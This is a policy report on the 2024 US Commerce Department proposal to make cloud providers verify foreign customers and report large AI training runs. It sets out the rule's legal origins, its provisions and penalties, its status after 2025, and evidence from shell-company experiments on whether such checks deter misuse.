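# Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers: deterring misuse or revealing frontier AI training

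## Cloud computing, customer checks and the origin of the 2024 proposal

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty legally requires a company to establish who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before and during service. Banks have had such duties for decades. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a KYC duty for American companies that rent out computers over the internet. Providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large artificial intelligence (AI) model.

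The identity checks in the 2024 proposal grew out of an effort, begun in 2021, to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers. The requirement to report AI training came from the AI debate of 2023, when some officials and researchers wanted the government to know who was building powerful models. American policymakers have since also turned to customer checks to keep computing power away from rival states.

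### Renting a computer

Cloud computing means using someone else's computers over a network and usually paying by use. Mell and Grance (2011) wrote the standard American definition, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. They describe on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that a provider can hand out and take back quickly, with little effort on either side. They also sort cloud services into three models, which differ in how much the customer controls.

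With software as a service, the customer gets a finished application, such as browser e-mail or a chatbot. With platform as a service, the provider supplies the operating system and programming tools, and the customer supplies the program. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing power, storage and networking, and chooses nearly everything that runs on them. The 2024 proposal took its legal definition of IaaS from a 2021 executive order. Under that definition, a service is IaaS if the customer can run software "that is not predefined", whether the customer rents a whole machine or part of one, and even if the service is a free trial.

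A person who types questions into a chatbot is using a model that a company has already trained, and the company can read the questions and refuse to answer them. A person who rents infrastructure brings their own software. The provider knows who pays the bill and how heavily the machines are being used, but it cannot check finer details, such as what data the customer is using, without access to the customer's code and data (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). A KYC duty for IaaS therefore covers people who rent machines but not people who only use somebody else's finished model.

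A customer rents computing power through an account, a formal business relationship in which the provider records the transactions. Some account holders are resellers, who buy computing power to sell it on. The proposal calls a reseller a foreign reseller if it is a foreign person, meaning anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law or a person located in the United States. An American provider that sells to a foreign reseller may know the reseller but none of the customers further down the chain.

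Renting out computing power also leaves the supplier with more control than selling the hardware. A company that has sold a chip has little say over what happens to it afterwards. Heim and Egan observe in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a renter gets computing power only from moment to moment, while the provider meters the use for billing and can cut it off at any time. This accounts for much of the interest in cloud providers as a point of control.

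### Training a model and running it

An AI model of the kind at issue here is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights. Computers repeatedly run the model on a great many examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, computes an answer without changing the weights. One answer takes very little computation, whereas training a large model is a single job that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

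Developers train AI models on clusters, which are groups of specialised AI chips with fast connections between them. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of the day, needed thousands to tens of thousands of these chips, and that the techniques of the time required the chips to be housed together. Building a cluster costs so much that AI developers often rent. Some instead own their data centers, and others have close partnerships with one or two of the largest cloud companies, so the distinction between provider and customer is not always clear.

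The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The total for a training run is roughly

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds of training.

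Legal texts on AI use both FLOP, which measures an amount of work as kilometres measure distance, and FLOP per second, which measures speed. Running 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) takes about 10^24 FLOP. Ten times as many chips would reach the same total in three days. The White House's provisional reporting threshold in 2023 was 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that total.

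### What a bank does

The cloud duty is modelled on financial regulation. International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing require banks to verify identities, keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Heim and colleagues cite these rules as one precedent for making a private company an intermediary between the state and the people it regulates.

When a customer asks an American bank for an account, the bank first collects the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It then verifies these details against something other than the customer's word, such as a passport, a company register or a credit agency's files. The bank does not have to be certain, but it needs procedures that let it form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer really is. These written procedures are called its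 customer identification program.

A company can be a shell, so the bank also looks for its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. American rules have set the ownership threshold at 25 percent and also include one person with significant responsibility for running the company, so that the bank can identify someone even when ownership is widely spread.

After the account opens, the bank works out what the customer's business should look like and watches for payments that do not fit, such as sudden large transfers from abroad to a shop, or a run of deposits each just below a reporting limit. If the bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, and the law forbids it to tell the customer about the report.

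These steps provide two kinds of information. Through identification, verification and the search for owners, a bank learns who the customer is, but it could do all three without learning what the money is for. Monitoring and reporting concern what the customer does. In a cloud version, an identity check would provide the first kind of information, and a report that somebody is training a large model would provide the second.

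### From a cyber emergency to reports of AI training

A US president needs authority from a statute to order companies to collect data on their customers. For the cloud duty, that statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the act allows them to regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so the duty covers only foreign customers.

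President Obama declared the national emergency on 1 April 2015 in Executive Order 13694, the White House's *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015). The order froze the American property of people the Treasury found responsible for serious cyber attacks from abroad, including attacks on critical infrastructure and thefts of trade secrets. It gave cloud providers no new duties, but the later orders all build on its declaration of emergency. President Trump extended the emergency for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so it remains in force.

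Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), brought cloud providers into US know-your-customer policy on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. The order addressed the difficulty of investigating foreign attackers who rent servers in the United States. After American investigators trace an attack to a rented server, they need to go through a legal process to obtain the provider's records. In that time, the attacker can move to another rented server and destroy the evidence on the first. Tracing the attacker may be even harder if they rented through a foreign reseller. In a statement on the day of signing, the White House (2021) called this a "security loophole".

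Trump's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would also keep records of the person's name, national identification number and address, the means and source of payment, e-mail and telephone details, and the internet addresses from which the person used the account, with dates and times. The order also let the Secretary prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for persons in particular foreign jurisdictions, if there were reasonable grounds to link them to malicious cyber activity. The order was already drawing on banking law, as these "special measures" closely resemble a power that Congress gave the Treasury in 2001 against foreign banks and countries with a money-laundering problem.

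The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021 without a proposed rule. On 24 September the Department of Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask the public for help before drafting a rule. Its stated aims, which did not include AI training, were to deter foreign cyber actors from using American IaaS and to help investigate them. The department drew heavily on banking for its questions, asking what "customer due diligence" should mean for a cloud provider and whether providers should report suspicious account activity. It also asked whether a provider could check foreigners without, in practice, checking everybody, since a provider has to learn something about every customer to tell which ones are foreign.

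The Commerce Department received twenty-one comments. It summarised them more than two years later in the preamble to its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the department's export controls. Many commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of services. Some thought the effort would fail because malicious actors could get around identity checks, and others expected the special measures to drive foreign customers to non-American clouds. Most of those who wrote about cost expected compliance to be expensive. Commenters also reported that providers had no uniform practice, but normally required only an e-mail address and a payment method to open an account, far less than a bank asks for.

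While that rule was pending, the development of powerful AI models gave policymakers another reason to want information about cloud customers. In September 2023, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* described a plan to make cloud companies report customers who were building such models. If a company in the Middle East, for example, started building a large language model on Amazon's cloud, the report would, at least in theory, give American authorities an early warning. According to Semafor, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had been advocating similar know-your-customer mechanisms. The next month, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed one in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would keep records and report high-risk entities to the government. The scheme would use a threshold of computing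 power, adjustable over time, to cover the development of high-risk frontier models and leave other developers alone. Egan and Heim were concerned with the models' capabilities rather than with hackers renting servers.

President Biden acted on the idea on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.2(c) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose that American IaaS providers report any foreign customer who rents their machines to train a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious ...". Foreign resellers would have to give the same information to the American provider, which would pass it to the Commerce Department. To extend the identity checks of 2021 to foreign resellers, Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary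 180 days to propose that providers make sure those resellers verify their customers too.

Biden issued these two subsections under the emergency declared in 2015, and in his letter to Congress he presented them as further steps to deal with it. A duty to report AI training could rest on that emergency only if large AI models were connected to cyber attacks, and the phrase about malicious cyber-enabled activity makes that connection. In the preamble to the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that foreign malicious actors could rent large-scale computing to train models that assist or automate their attacks. That worry is plausible, but the test depends on what a model might be able to do, whatever its maker intends, so a foreign company with no interest in hacking would fall under the duty as soon as its model was powerful enough.

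The AI duty thus built on a cybersecurity instrument almost three years older. The 90 days ended on Sunday 28 January 2024, and the proposal appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It covered both the identity checks and the training reports, but its title came from the 2021 order and did not mention AI. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the AI order finally prompted the government to move ahead with the older rule.

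### The two purposes

The *deterrence purpose* of customer checks is to discourage, exclude or trace people who would use rented computers to do harm and who have a reason to hide. The checks serve this purpose if such a person gives up or goes elsewhere, if the provider turns them away, or if investigators later find their true name in the records.

The *visibility purpose* of customer checks is to inform an authority that a large model is being trained, and by whom, early enough for it to respond. This purpose applies even when the customer is law-abiding and has given its real name.

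## What the proposed rule would have required

The regulation the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 has eleven sections, numbered 7.300 to 7.310. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, holds the text as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). Most of the regulation concerns identity checks and the misuse of rented servers. Section 7.308 is devoted to training reports, which the other sections mention only in passing.

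An example with one customer shows how the sections fit together. Aurvik AB, an invented Swedish company, builds language models and wants to rent AI chips from a large American cloud provider. The example assumes the rule is in force exactly as the department drafted it.

### Opening the account

The rule applies to any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers, which may adopt the customer identification program of the provider they buy from. It does not apply to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had argued in 2021 that covering subsidiaries would go beyond Trump's order, and the department agreed in the preamble. Aurvik might therefore avoid the rule by renting from the provider's Irish subsidiary, unless that subsidiary was reselling its parent's capacity and so counted as a foreign reseller. The department estimated that the rule would affect between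 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also sells cloud computing, which the department thought unlikely.

Aurvik goes to the American parent. The provider first has to work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, because the rule does not apply if they are. In 2021 the department had asked whether a provider could check foreigners without checking everybody. In 2024 it proposed a compromise in which the provider collects identifying information from every applicant but has to verify only the foreign ones. If an applicant claims to be American, the provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to check the claim.

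The draft keeps the 25 percent ownership threshold that banks use to identify beneficial owners, and also counts any individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer. Suppose Aurvik's founder, who lives in Stockholm, holds 45 percent of the shares, an American investor 30 percent, the Swedish chief executive 15 percent and a former employee 10 percent. The founder and the investor are beneficial owners because of their shares, and the chief executive is one because she runs the company, but the former employee is not. The provider needs the full set of details only for the founder and the chief executive, because the investor is a US person.

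Incorporating in the United States would not exempt Aurvik from the rule. A Delaware company is a US person, but the founder's 45 percent stake would give it a foreign beneficial owner. The line between control and influence is less clear, and the department asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

Before it opens the account, the provider has to obtain nearly all the details that Trump's order had listed, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet that Aurvik pays with. It also needs to know which country's laws Aurvik is organized under and where it will use the service from. Aurvik can't supply the internet addresses and times of its future visits in advance, so the provider in effect has to log them for as long as the account is in use. The department dropped national identification numbers from the list because it concluded from the comments that verifying them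 would be too burdensome and that providers could establish identity without them.

The provider then checks what Aurvik has told it, applying the same "reasonable belief" standard that banks use. It can rely on documents, other methods or both, and it chooses its procedures according to risk, considering what it sells, how customers open accounts and what information it can get. A provider could reasonably ask more of a customer renting thousands of AI chips than of one renting a small web server, but it would have to check both.

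The proposed rule would have required providers to have written procedures for cases where they could not verify a customer, such as when a chief executive's passport looks forged. These would set out when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use under closer monitoring, and when to close an account after attempts at verification had failed. The draft was not quite consistent, because it required providers to verify a customer before opening an account but also to set terms on which an unverified customer could use one. The department invited comments on whether to allow access before verification, so it had apparently not decided.

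### What the provider keeps and what it sends

Aurvik passes the check, and the provider files the details it collected, a copy or description of the documents it relied on, and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. The provider must keep this record for at least two years after Aurvik closes the account or last uses it, so that investigators can request it if they later suspect the account. Aurvik must report any new beneficial owner, and the provider must periodically check that its information is still accurate.

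The provider keeps the record and must protect it from outsiders and from employees who don't need to see it. Each year, under § 7.304, the provider sends the government a certification that describes its verification methods, states how many customers it has and names its foreign resellers. The certification must also give the number of foreign accounts the provider has failed to verify and the date it will shut down each one if it remains unverified. The government does not automatically receive a list of foreign customers, so Aurvik, as an ordinary verified customer, is not named.

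Two items in the certification concerned AI. The provider would have had to describe its procedures for identifying foreign persons who wanted to train a covered model, and the tools it used to detect a training run. The department could have used these descriptions to judge how well a provider could detect large training runs, even in a year when the provider had none to report.

The department could have requested any provider's written program, and the provider would have had to supply it within ten days. The department could also have pointed out shortcomings, requested an audit, and further assessed providers it considered risky. An existing provider would probably have had a year from the publication of a final rule to comply, while a new one would have had to submit its certification before serving its first foreign customer.

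The draft has no general equivalent of the suspicious-activity reports that banks file. Providers only have to describe their process for reporting malicious activity. The department asked for comments on whether providers should also send it "red flags", its term for signs of possible malicious activity, which suggests it was considering something closer to the banking model.

### Renting through a reseller

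Suppose that Aurvik instead rents from a Singaporean company that resells the American provider's capacity. The department can't easily regulate the Singaporean company directly, so it makes the American provider responsible. Under § 7.303, the provider must ensure that each of its foreign resellers has its own customer identification program, with the same standards for collecting, verifying and keeping identity information. The provider must certify those programs every year along with its own, and give the department a copy of any of them within ten days of a request.

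An American provider would also have had to supervise its resellers, whose customers it might never deal with. If it received evidence that a reseller was not running a proper program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

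Even if the reseller were diligent, its records of Aurvik's identity would be in Singapore. The American provider would have to collect information about the reseller's program, but nothing in § 7.303 or § 7.304 requires it to collect the names of the reseller's verified customers. American investigators could expect the records to exist, which they cannot today, but they might still need the cooperation of a foreign company or government to get them.

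### Excluding a person or a country

Identifying customers does not by itself block any of them, so § 7.307 carries over two special measures from the 2021 order that let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them. One applies to a person who has shown a pattern of obtaining American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of offering it to others who use it that way.

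The other is aimed at a whole country. If a significant number of foreign persons there obtain or resell American IaaS for malicious use, the measure can cover any foreign person located in that country. Aurvik could therefore lose its account without having done anything wrong. The measure requires a finding about cyber attacks, so a country whose companies merely trained powerful models would not qualify, even though the measure's breadth makes it look like a tool for keeping computing power from rival states.

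The Secretary has to consult six other senior officials, including the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and publish an unclassified explanation. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary must consider the harm to legitimate business and whether American providers would suffer a significant competitive disadvantage. For a country, the relevant factors include how far it is a source of attacks and whether it has a legal assistance treaty with the United States. A determination lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary extends it.

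The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would begin. According to the preamble, a determination would take effect 30 days after its publication. Under the draft text, the measure would apply "as soon as" the Secretary issues the determination, but providers would not have to carry it out for 180 days. The draft's two statements could be compatible if the 180 days are a grace period for providers, but the preamble's 30 days fit neither, and a final rule would have had to resolve the conflict. The timing matters because six months' notice would give an attacker ample time to move elsewhere.

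### Reporting a training run

Aurvik starts with a small model, which nobody has to report. On 1 March, it signs a new agreement with the American provider for a much larger training run, to begin on 10 March. The provider now has to decide whether this is a "covered transaction" under § 7.308, which means a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a covered model.

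A covered model must have the technical characteristics of a "dual-use foundation model", or some other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that "could be used to aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". The U.S. Department of Commerce lists social engineering, vulnerability discovery, denial-of-service attacks, data poisoning, target selection, disinformation, and the remote control of cyber operations as examples. The focus on cyber misuse reflects the emergency on which the rule depends. Disinformation fits less well, since the rule elsewhere defines malicious cyber activity as compromising computers, networks or the information on them.

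The draft rule addresses other dangers only indirectly. The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Biden's order, which defines it to include models that could help people make biological or nuclear weapons or that could evade human control. But under the draft's wording, a model that could help design a pathogen but was useless to a hacker would not be covered. This gap might not have mattered much, because the definition also covers any model that meets technical conditions the department would publish separately. The preamble mentions the amount of computation as one possible condition, so a compute threshold could have been used to settle most cases without anyone having to judge what the model could do.

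The draft gives four examples of covered transactions. Aurvik's agreement closely matches the first, in which a foreign company signs a contract to train a model on an American provider's machines and the planned model meets the technical conditions.

In the second example, an American company invests in a foreign one and provides part of the investment as credits for its computing service. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model, the investment itself is a covered transaction. This matters because cloud companies have often invested in the AI developers they supply.

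In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the model at first falls below the technical conditions. After training starts, changes to the procedure or new insight into the model's capabilities give the company reason to believe that the finished model will meet them. The transaction becomes reportable at that point. Aurvik would have been in much the same position if it had quietly expanded its original small run.

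In the fourth case, an American company trains a covered model for a foreign customer on computers that it keeps in a third company's facility. The American company has to report the training, but the facility's owner does not.

In each case, the duty depends on what the provider knows. The draft borrows its *knowledge standard* from US export controls. Under that standard, a provider knows a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and the department can infer that awareness if the provider deliberately avoided the facts. If Aurvik's engineers have described the planned run to the provider's sales staff, the provider cannot plead ignorance on the grounds that nobody told its lawyers. The standard is harder to apply when a customer reveals nothing and the provider sees only how heavily the customer is using the machines.

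The provider has 15 days from the covered transaction, or from learning of it, to file its report. If the 15 days start with the agreement of 1 March, the report is due by 16 March, six days into the run. They could start earlier, because the draft counts a proposed transaction as a transaction.

If Aurvik is renting through Singapore, the reseller has the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which must file with the department within 30 days of the transaction. The department might then first learn of the run on 31 March, three weeks after it began. A reseller that learns of a covered transaction 40 days after it happens still has 15 days to report it, even though the provider's 30-day deadline has already passed.

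### What the report contains

The first part of the report identifies Aurvik. It repeats most of the details that the provider collected at the start, including payment information and the log of internet addresses, and adds the ultimate beneficial owner. The second part describes the training run:

- the estimated number of computational operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of AI chip that does most of the work;
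- how Aurvik stores and protects the model's weights, and any security breaches in the past four years that gave somebody unauthorised access to weights or source code.

The department would learn from these items who is training a large model, roughly how large it is, and how easily somebody could steal it. The form has no specific question about what Aurvik wants the model for or about the results of any safety tests. The department could ask for more information about activities or risks that raise national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to reply.

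Much of this information would have to come from Aurvik. A provider can see which chips it has rented out and for how long, but not how a customer guards its weights or whether the customer had a breach three years ago. The provider would still have to certify that the report is true, correct and complete, and fix any error within 15 days of learning of it. Nothing in § 7.308 requires the customer to answer the provider's questions, so a provider would be wise to require this in its contracts.

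Once the department has the report, § 7.308 gives it no power to stop or pause the training run, or to make training wait for approval. The section provides for cutting off a foreign reseller that fails to comply, but not one that files its reports properly.

The department may have had another way to intervene. Under § 7.305, after assessing a provider's compliance, it could recommend measures against the risk that a foreign customer trains a covered model, or review a transaction under its older rules on the supply chain for information and communications technology. Those rules allow it to prohibit certain transactions, but Aurvik's run would not necessarily meet their conditions. A training report might give the department a reason to look at Aurvik, but the department would need separate authority to act.

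### Penalties

Providers, by contrast, face civil and criminal penalties under § 7.309. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If Aurvik's training contract is worth $50 million, failing to report it could cost the provider up to $100 million. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

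These penalties apply to a missing training report as well as to a missing customer identification program. The draft also prohibits false statements to the department, including those made "indirectly through any other person". Aurvik itself could plausibly be liable if it lied to the provider and the lie ended up in a report.

### Which clause serves which purpose

The draft's opening section gives its aims as keeping records for law enforcement, preventing foreign persons from using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, and safeguarding national security. It introduces the AI provisions only by referring to Biden's order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), mentions the AI order in its headline, but the aims in its subheading are to detect and prevent foreign cyber attacks and to stop others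 from using American services against American interests. Neither presents finding out who is training large models as an aim in its own right, so that purpose has to be inferred from what the clauses do.

| Section | What it does | Purpose it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| § 7.302 | Identifies foreign customers and preserves the records | Deterrence; the same details also go into training reports |
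| § 7.303 | Extends identification to foreign resellers | Deterrence |
| §§ 7.304–7.305 | Certification and inspection of providers | Deterrence, apart from the items on detecting and addressing AI training |
| § 7.306 | Excuses providers that prevent abuse by other means | Deterrence |
| § 7.307 | Excludes persons or countries tied to cyber attacks | Deterrence |
| § 7.308 | Reports large training runs to the department | Visibility |

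Section 7.306, on exemptions, is the clearest evidence that the two purposes are separate. A provider can apply to be excused from customer identification if it has an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". Under this program, the provider watches accounts for red flags, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and responds by contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying the police. Senior management must approve the program, and the provider must train its staff and update the program as attackers change their methods.

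Before granting an exemption, the Secretary would have consulted the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Voluntarily helping criminal investigations with forensic information would have counted in a provider's favour, as would joining other providers in sharing data on abuse in ways that protect privacy. The Secretary could have revoked the exemption at any time.

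An exempt provider would not have had to run or certify a customer identification program, but it would still have had to file training reports. The draft explicitly barred the Secretary from granting exemptions from the reporting requirement in § 7.308 or from the penalties. To deter misuse, then, the department was willing to accept good monitoring of customers' activity in place of routine identity checks. Monitoring for abuse could not replace training reports, because it would not flag a law-abiding company that was training a large model.

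The limit may also have a legal explanation. The preamble cites two presidential powers to grant exemptions, one in each executive order, and both concern customer identification, so the department may have thought it had no authority to exempt anyone from training reports. Either way, the draft treats the two duties as separable.

They are not completely independent, however. If Aurvik's provider has an exemption, it can open the account without the rule's identity checks. But when Aurvik signs up for its large run on 1 March, the provider needs the founder's name, the source of payment and the log of internet addresses for its report. An exempt provider would therefore still have to identify foreign customers who might train covered models. It would also no longer have to file the yearly certification, in which other providers describe how they detect training runs. The department would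 still be entitled to the reports, but it would have less information to judge whether the provider was likely to miss runs it should report.

### What became of the proposal

The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024. That July, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the regulations to which the rule was to be added from part 7 of the federal code to part 791. A final version would therefore have different section numbers from the draft.

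Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did far more damage to the proposed rule. The training reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers came from that order, while the basic duty to identify foreign customers came from Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984. The proposal's list of legal authorities includes the 2021 order and an earlier one on technology supply chains, but not the AI order. The department could probably still require the identity checks on that basis. The training reports would be harder to justify because the 2021 order does not mention AI training, and a new presidential order would be a much safer legal basis.

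Executive Order 13984 probably still stands, because revoking Biden's order did not undo it and the national emergency on which it rests continues. The department would therefore still have authority to pursue the older half of the proposal.

There is no clear sign that the proposed rule has been finalized. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* describes it as still not final in May 2026. VOVE ID sells identity verification, so it has an interest in persuading cloud companies that the duty is coming. It predicts that the training reports will survive because the executive orders require them, but does not mention that one of those orders is no longer in force. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the November 2026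 rule on remote access to computing power amends the export-control regulations, a separate body of law, so that rule does not finalize the proposal either.

It is unclear whether the department has withdrawn the proposal or left it pending. A final rule or formal withdrawal would normally appear in the Federal Register. A rule still in preparation would normally appear in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations, under the number RIN 0694-AJ35.

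## Customer checks as a deterrent to malicious foreign users

In the opening paragraph of the preamble to its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department said that foreign attackers rent ordinary American servers to steal secrets, spy and target critical infrastructure, and that they could rent large clusters to train AI models for their attacks. The department presented the second threat as an extension of the first, but the two need different evidence. Attackers already rent ordinary servers, often for a few dollars a month. Training a large model for hacking would cost many millions, and the preamble gives no example of an attacker doing it.

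The argument about ordinary servers depends on four premises: rented American servers matter to foreign attackers, providers carry out the checks properly, false identities are hard to get, and an attacker rejected by one provider cannot find an equally good server elsewhere. If the last two are false, the checks could still be worthwhile, but only if the records help investigators afterwards.

### Rented servers in foreign intrusions

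Attackers rarely connect to their victims directly. Traffic from a server in Virginia looks less suspicious to an American company than traffic from Moscow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, foreign attackers rent American virtual servers for this reason and to evade government surveillance, then abandon the accounts before anyone can investigate.

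One of the best-documented cases is the 2016 hacking of the Democratic Party, for which the US Department of Justice charged Russian military intelligence officers in *United States v. Netyksho* (2018). According to the indictment, the officers controlled their malware through a leased computer in Arizona and copied stolen files to another in Illinois. They gave fictitious names and addresses, used hundreds of e-mail accounts and paid mainly in bitcoin. In December 2020, the security company FireEye reported that the hackers who had compromised the software company SolarWinds mostly used virtual servers in each victim's country. Trump signed the order on cloud customers five weeks later.

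Attackers have kept renting servers since then. In August 2025, American and allied agencies warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using virtual private servers to get into telecommunications networks around the world. The hackers also used routers they had broken into, which did not require opening an account.

These cases show that foreign attackers rent servers, some of them American, but not how much they depend on them. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the president, looked into this at the White House's request. In a working draft of its report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the committee concluded that the scale of the abuse was poorly understood. Government officials who briefed it could not specify which type of abuse worried them most.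 The companies that would have to pay for customer checks had an obvious interest in the committee's conclusions, but the government could have countered them with data and apparently did not.

The government's strongest point is that attackers can replace their servers before investigators get the provider's records. NSTAC agreed that setting up new servers takes only hours or minutes. An identity check could help only by slowing attackers down, because each new account would be harder to open. Investigators would still have to request the records, so the legal process would be no faster.

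How much customer checks would slow an attacker depends on how many accounts they need. If a convincing false identity costs $200, a spy who needs one account pays $200, while a criminal who goes through 500 throwaway accounts pays $100,000. The criminal could save money by renting many servers through one account, since the proposal requires a check for each account, not each server. But then a provider that discovers one malicious server can find all the others. The checks should be a bigger problem for someone who attacks in bulk than for an intelligence service with a few important targets.

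### Whether companies would do the checking

A KYC duty relies on private companies to ask questions that may lose them business. Researchers have tested how well companies do this in another trade, the sale of shell companies. International standards require the sellers to identify the real owner of each company they set up. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) reports results from a field experiment with 1,264 firms in 182 countries. The wider project covered more firms and ran a second round a decade later.

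The researchers invented 21 international consultants and sent e-mails in their names to firms that set up companies. Each consultant wanted a company for ordinary-sounding reasons, such as limiting liability and reducing tax, and asked which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers varied the consultants' nationalities and the wording of the e-mails. Some consultants came from wealthy countries with little corruption. Others worked in government procurement in countries with a lot of it, or claimed to work for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia and came from a country that firms might associate with terrorism. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the customer's profile.

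*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the first round, from 2010 and 2011. The researchers made 7,146 approaches. More than 60 percent got no reply and 747 were refused. In 1,418 cases the firm asked for photo identification, certified or uncertified. In the remaining 616 cases, 22 percent of the replies, the firm was willing to set up a company without any identification. On average, a customer would have needed about 11 approaches to get an untraceable company.

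American firms replied less often than others, but more than 40 percent of their replies offered to set up a company without asking for identification. Firms in offshore financial centers were much stricter. A customer there would have needed more than 25 approaches to get such an offer, compared with about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD, which had helped to write the rules.

The customer's risk profile made surprisingly little difference. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that, outside the United States, 8.7 percent of e-mails from low-risk consultants led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.9 percent of those from consultants who seemed likely to be corrupt and 5.4 percent of those with the terrorism profile. This is discouraging for the 2024 proposal, which let providers choose their procedures according to risk, because that freedom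 does not help if a provider treats suspicious customers like any others.

The second round, in 2020 and 2021, came after governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. Ten percent of approaches led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7 percent in the first round. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because they had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed, but they found no sign of improvement. They also point out that many countries had introduced public registers of owners without verifying the entries, such as one in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

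The experiment tested whether firms would ask for documents, so it doesn't show whether they would have spotted a forged one. It also covered many firms that no government supervised, and supervision may matter a good deal. Sharman (2014) reports in *Global Shell Games* that telling American firms about the international standard had no significant effect, but falsely telling them that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rule made them more careful. Zimmerman concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the firms.

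The 2024 proposal included yearly certifications, audits and heavy penalties, so large cloud providers would probably have complied better than the average seller of shell companies. Small resellers abroad, beyond the department's direct reach, are more like the firms in the experiment.

### What identity checks have done to phishing and spam

NSTAC asked for evidence that customer checks work for cloud services. One government official told the committee that they had no data on whether the requirement would be useful, and the committee heard of no rigorous studies. The closest evidence comes from domain names, which are internet addresses such as example.com. Criminals use them for fake shops and for phishing sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Like rented servers, domain names are cheap and take only minutes to buy online, and criminals discard them after use. A registry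 runs each ending, such as .com or .dk, and companies called registrars sell the names.

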